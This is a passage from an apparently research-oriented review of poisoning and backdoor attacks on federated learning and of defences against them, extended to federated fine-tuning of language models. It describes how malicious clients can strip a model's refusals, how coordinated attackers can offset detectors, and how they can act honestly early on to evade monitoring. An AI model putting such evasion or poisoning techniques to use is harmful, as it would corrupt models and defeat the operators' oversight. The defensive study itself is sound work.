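Backdoors may also need very few clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, model poisoning needed 8 clients, or 0.01% of the total, which is the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for that kind of attack. Data poisoning needed 400 clients, or 0.5%, which is five times their limit for data poisoning. The server used plain averaging. Limiting the size of updates would have made the attack harder, but Lycklama and colleagues' persistent attacker got past such a limit by choosing rare inputs.

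### Seventeen defences under the same conditions

Results are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own attacks and settings. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by testing 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and client data.

The table shows averages over all these conditions for some of the defences. The first two columns of figures give accuracy under model poisoning, which was untargeted. The last two give the success rate of targeted attacks, which were mostly backdoors.

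| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

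Norm bounding ranked third among the defences against untargeted attacks on MNIST, which fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that a defence that takes little computation can be enough. Against targeted attacks it was hardly better than plain averaging. MultiKrum was the best defence against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain averaging against untargeted ones on MNIST. FLTrust led in three of the four columns, again with the help of its clean data. The best choice from this table depends on which attack an operator is most worried about.

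Surprisingly, sending random noise and reversing the direction of honest updates were among the three most damaging untargeted attacks overall, along with one designed to get past Krum. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while the more sophisticated LIE attack lowered it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute LIE's poor result to a formula that made its changes too small for this dataset.

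This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues, who list random noise and reversed updates among the naive attacks. The difference comes largely from averaging over defences. Naive attacks do enormous damage to defences that can't handle large outliers, but little to defences designed to handle them. They are worth including in a test because some published defences fail even against them.

The benchmark shares some of the weaknesses that Khan and colleagues criticise. Both datasets consist of small images, and every client takes part in every round, so the tests resemble a small consortium much more than a network of phones. However, the benchmark did measure running time. The median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long.

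### Deployment and official guidance

Few of these defences were in use when Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote. They report that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice in 2021, because it is efficient, and cite Gboard, Siri and WeBank as examples. Their argument relies heavily on protecting devices with malware scanning and checks that a phone and its software are genuine. Those measures make model poisoning difficult, but they don't stop the owner of a genuine phone from typing misleading text.

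*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on attacks against AI systems. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary and intends them mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. They cover machine learning in general, including federated learning, where an attacker can use model poisoning to make a model unusable.

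NIST advises that operators can usually detect untargeted poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, because the damage is large, but adds that it may be better to prevent the damage during training than to discover it later. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less optimistic about monitoring. They argue that an operator may never notice an attack that holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, because nobody knows how well the model would have done without the attack.

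NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommends restricting access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping verifiable records of its origin. A company with one central dataset can do all of this, but a federated server would have to trust each client to do it. NIST also warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and recommends using strong adaptive attacks to test defences against adversarial examples.

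The guidance also describes real attacks on finished models. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using gradient-based methods like PGD.

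These examples suggest that real attackers often choose the simplest method that works, so simple attacks belong in an evaluation even if they aren't enough on their own. Neither the examples nor Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates show how often anyone tries to poison a federated model. The estimates are based on what an attack would cost, not on records of attempts.

Such records would be hard to compile. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* points out that investigating an incident requires evidence of who acted, what changed and when, in a form that others can verify. A central training system can keep logs and track where its data came from. In federated learning, privacy protections and differences between clients make this evidence much harder to obtain. A small loss of accuracy or a well-hidden backdoor might never be noticed, so a lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence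 that none had happened.

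## Do the methods carry over to language models?

Most of the tests described so far were built for small image classifiers. Organisations such as hospitals, which hold medical text they can't share, may now want to fine-tune a language model together. Switching to language models changes what clients send to the server and what counts as tampering.

### Small updates in two pieces

A language model with billions of weights is expensive to train and to transmit, so clients often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay fixed, and each client trains only a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

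$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only about 65,500 numbers.

Smaller updates take less work to compare, but different pairs of $B$ and $A$ can describe the same change. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers. One client sends $B=2$ and $A=3$, and another sends $B=-2$ and $A=-3$. Both products equal 6, so the changes are identical, but the updates are opposites if the server compares $B$ and $A$ separately. If it averages them separately, both averages are zero, and so is their product. Clients that start each round from the same $B$ and $A$ are less likely to send such different values, but the server still has to decide whether to compare $B$ and $A$ separately or compare their product.

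### No fixed list of answers

Several tests for backdoors in image models rely on a fixed set of classes. AGSD checks whether perturbed images are mostly assigned to one class, BackdoorIndicator looks for the class that keeps its planted images, and BaFFLe counts errors class by class. A chatbot has no fixed set of classes, and a request can have thousands of good answers. An attacker might want the model to give dangerous instructions, insert faulty code or favour a product.

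Researchers therefore often use another model to judge the answers, but the results can depend on the judging method. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports two ratings of one untampered model's answers to harmful requests. A string-matching rule rated 79% of the answers as safe, while a language model trained as a safety judge rated only 43% as safe.

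### Malicious clients that train normally

Ye and colleagues studied a data poisoning attack that needs no trigger and targets a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Malicious clients run the normal training program on examples of an assistant complying with such requests.

The main tests used Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and ten clients, three of them malicious. The server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients' data consisted of conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients used either a public dataset or examples written by another language model. The table shows how often the safety judge rated answers to harmful requests as safe.

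| Model | LMSYS-Chat, public attack data | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack data | WildChat, public attack data | WildChat, generated attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Plain averaging | 26.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Best of six existing defences | 27.9% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Clean-up with existing examples | 44.2% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Clean-up with another model's examples | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 72.5% |
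| Clean-up with the model's own examples | 72.9% | 72.7% | 57.7% | 62.1% |

The existing defences included the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FoolsGold and DnC. According to the paper's abstract, they improved safety by at most 4 percentage points, but some gains in these main tests were larger, reaching 5.4 points when measured by the safety judge and 15 by the string-matching rule. Every defended model was still far less safe than the untampered one.

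Ye and colleagues think the defences failed because honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and differ only in the subject of the requests. When they compared the updates of ten clients, four of them malicious, the honest and malicious updates didn't form separate clusters.

The main tests were also unusually difficult for some of the defences. With three clients in a round, Krum's proof holds only if none of them is malicious, and at least two were malicious in about 18% of rounds. But small rounds probably don't fully explain the poor results, because Krum and DnC also did badly in tests with 50 and 100 clients, where they raised the judge's score by less than six points.

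### Cleaning up after training

Ye and colleagues' own defence repairs the finished model rather than trying to identify the attackers. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model, or the model that needs repair.

Examples from another language model worked best and made the attacked model safer than the untampered one. The same procedure raised an untampered WildChat model from 43.3% to 74.6%, so much of the gain comes from safety training that the model had never had, rather than from reversing the attack. Whoever runs the server would have good reason to use this procedure even if they didn't suspect anyone of tampering.

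The clean-up reduced helpfulness only slightly on LMSYS-Chat, where the score on a standard test stayed at about 4.2 out of 10. On WildChat the score was 4.3 or 4.1, depending on the attack, compared with 4.75 for the untampered model.

Whoever runs the server also has to know what kind of harm to train against. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is an obvious choice, but few operators would think to train against a bias towards one company's products. Ye and colleagues tested direct requests but not backdoors with a secret trigger, which can survive fine-tuning in image models.

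### Recognising malicious updates from labelled examples

Other researchers have found that malicious LoRA updates can be recognisable after all. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before federated training began. It takes the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices, scales it to length 1 to get a vector $x$, and computes the probability that the update is malicious:

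$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x + c)}},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are learned from the examples. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight.

With Llama3.1-8B and three malicious clients out of ten, the safety judge rated 14.8% of answers as safe under plain averaging and 20.6% under MultiKrum, the best existing defence in that test. The best version of Safe-FedLLM reached 77.1%, slightly above the 75.8% of a model trained without attackers. These results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' failure to find clusters, because a classifier can learn from labelled examples to detect small differences that may not show up when updates are only compared with one another.

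But the labelled examples came from the same collections as the attackers' data, so the results provide little evidence of how well the classifier detects unfamiliar kinds of harm. Tao and colleagues also report that the classifier may work poorly on a different base model, and that it assumes clients start LoRA from the same random numbers used for the examples.

Its predictions also become less reliable as training changes the model. Two of the three versions therefore stop revising clients' scores after round 20, which would let an attacker behave honestly until then and keep a good score. The third version, usually the most effective, has each client train a second adapter used only for the check. An attacker who controls the client's software could train that adapter on harmless data.

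### Comparing several copies of a model

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) presents a detector for phones and other small devices that take part in training irregularly. The server trains several copies of a small language model, three in the main tests, and assigns a different random group of clients to each copy in every round. It then compares the copies' weights and their errors on a shared set of prompts. If one copy differs unusually from the others, the server looks for suspicious clients among those that trained it.

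The idea is that attackers will be spread unevenly across the groups and so push the copies apart. Suppose a share $p$ of clients is malicious, and their updates are shifted by $b$ on average. If $n$ clients train each copy with step size $\eta$, the expected squared distance between two copies after one round is

$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2 + p\,v_m + (1-p)\,v_h\Big),$$

where $v_m$ and $v_h$ measure how much malicious and honest updates vary among themselves.

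The formula also shows how attackers could hide. Suppose $v_h = 100$, a tenth of clients are malicious, and the shift has length 10, so $\lVert b\rVert^2 = 100$. If malicious updates vary as much as honest ones, the term in brackets rises from 100 to 109, which might be hard to notice. If the attackers all send the same update, $v_m$ is zero and the term falls to 90 + 9 = 99, so the copies end up slightly closer together than they would without an attack. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge that coordinated attackers can offset the signal in this way.

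Behfar and Mortier tested the method with 100 simulated clients and measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a malicious case as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. When a fifth of clients were available in each round, the method's AUC for detecting a backdoor was about 0.75–0.9. A detector based on the trimmed mean and update sizes settled at 0.65–0.7, and Flanders, which tracks updates over time, settled at about 0.55. Flanders may have been at a disadvantage because they reduced each update to 128 numbers before running Flanders on it.

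The detector's results depended heavily on the type of attack. In a comparison of three types, its AUC for attacks that scale up an update peaked at about 0.8 and later fell to 0.5–0.6. For attacks that shift the model slowly, its AUC was only 0.3–0.45, which means it usually gave honest cases higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

The training text was also artificial. Clients received short openings such as "Once upon a time," and the attackers added trigger phrases to theirs. Behfar and Mortier argue that such text is enough because the detector uses the pattern of updates, not the meaning of the text. But real clients write about different subjects in different languages, and that variation would raise $v_h$ and make an attack harder to detect.

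The server needs only the combined update for each copy to compare the copies, so in principle it could use this method under secure aggregation. Tracing the problem to one client would then be harder.

### CLAIR: looking for a shared structure

He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, use the structure of LoRA itself. Their method, CLAIR, assumes that honest clients have different $B$ matrices but nearly the same $A$, up to a change of coordinates. In other words, they all respond to the same few features of the input, each in its own way. If clients $j$ and $k$ are both honest, then

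$$W_j - W_k \approx (B_j - B_k)A,$$

so the original weights cancel out and the server doesn't need to know them. CLAIR proceeds as follows:

1. The server subtracts the weights of every pair of clients and stacks the differences into one tall matrix.
2. It splits this matrix into two parts. One part has as few independent directions as possible, and the other is zero for as many pairs as possible.
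3. It takes the shared directions from the first part and removes them from every difference. Almost nothing should remain for a pair of honest clients.
4. It keeps a client if little remains in its comparisons with at least half of the others.
5. It improves each remaining client's model by averaging away random error outside the shared directions, while preserving that client's own changes within them.

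As a simplified example, suppose each model has two weights and honest training changes only the first. Three honest clients send (6, 5), (8, 5) and (4, 5), and a corrupted client sends (5, 9). The honest clients all have the same second weight, and the corrupted client's differs from it by 4. Each honest client therefore agrees with two of the three others, and the corrupted client agrees with none.

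In the same example, CLAIR would miss a client that sent (50, 5), because its change lies entirely in the shared direction. The proof by He and colleagues that CLAIR finds the right clients assumes that every corrupted client's change lies at least partly outside the shared directions. It also assumes an honest majority, though this can be relaxed if the corrupted clients differ enough from one another.

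In simulations with simple linear models and 40% of clients corrupted, CLAIR found 99–100% of the corrupted clients when the weight matrices were 10 by 10 or 20 by 20, but only 75–80% when the matrices were 50 by 50.

He and colleagues also tested a small transformer with two attention blocks, far smaller than a modern language model. It had to continue a sequence of letters that had appeared earlier in the input. One of ten clients had trained on a mismatched version of the task, and CLAIR identified that client both when the honest clients had the same task and when their tasks differed. The table shows average accuracy for the nine honest clients.

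| Method | Same task | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Plain averaging | 62.9% | 76.0% |
| Averaging honest clients only | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| CLAIR | 78.5% | 77.9% |

CLAIR avoided the damage from plain averaging, but honest clients gained only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over training alone. The cut-off for a suspicious difference was 0.5 in one setting and 0.01 in the other, and a real server might not know which to use. The corrupted client had learned a different task, as an honest client with unusual data might, and wasn't trying to hide. The experiment therefore shows that CLAIR can find a client that differs, but not that it can recognise malice.

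### Screening a small part of the model

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. The server compares each client's changes to these layers with the latest changes from every client it has seen. If the clients seem to form two groups, the server rejects the more unusual one.

The tests had 200 clients, up to 40% of which trained on wrong words. The tests measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. When the share of attackers went from zero to 40%, one model's perplexity rose by 3% under FedLNS and by 28% under plain averaging. But its perplexity was already above 1,200 without an attack, so the model had learned very little. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers.

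### Strangers who each hold part of the model

Volunteers can also train a language model over the internet, with each computer holding only a few of the model's layers. Each computer passes its results, called activations, to the computer that holds the next layers, and gradients travel back. One corrupted computer can spoil the work of all the later ones, and robust averaging of updates doesn't address this.

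Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted checkers between the layers. Each checker keeps a running average $m_t$ of the activations it sees:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t,$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the current average across computers and $\beta$ is 0.9. It does the same for gradients. If a computer's output is too far from the running average by any of four measures, the checker records a violation. Five violations usually lead to a ban, though a computer can work off old ones by behaving well.

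The next table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of banned computers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious computers that the checkers caught.

| Model size and attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, random activations | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 billion, mixture of attacks | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| 1.2 billion, old activations sent again | 37.5% | 100% |
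| 4 billion, mixture of activation attacks | 94.9% | 68.6% |

In the test with old activations, the checkers banned five honest computers for every three malicious ones. They also missed every computer that flipped the signs of some gradients, though these attacks did limited damage. The model's final error was 3.94–3.99, compared with 3.82 without an attack.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect can't do much harm, and they prove that such attacks can move training only a limited distance from a good solution. This is reassuring about attempts to disrupt training, but less so about backdoors, which they didn't test, because a backdoor can work without raising the average error much. The method also needs a first phase with only honest computers, which lasted 1,000 steps in most tests and would be hard to guarantee in a project open to anyone.

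### Adversarial robustness as a signal

These detectors examine weights, activations, gradients or errors on ordinary prompts. None uses adversarial robustness as its signal, and whether one could is an open question. Ye et al. and Tao et al. measure how models answer harmful requests, but only to score the defences, not to detect tampering during training.

The tests for image models don't transfer directly. PGD changes each pixel by a tiny amount, but text consists of separate words, and replacing a single word can change the right answer. Robust accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare against, which most chatbot requests don't have.

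A server could try a looser version by giving the model the same harmful requests after every round, along with attempts to talk it out of refusing, and checking whether it refuses less often. Ye and colleagues' attack cut the safety judge's score from 66% to 26% or less on LMSYS-Chat, so direct requests alone would probably have revealed it by the end of training. But the score also depends on honest clients' data, so a drop may not mean tampering. When nobody attacked, the score was 23 points lower with WildChat than with LMSYS-Chat. A backdoor that made the model comply only after a secret phrase could also leave the score unchanged.
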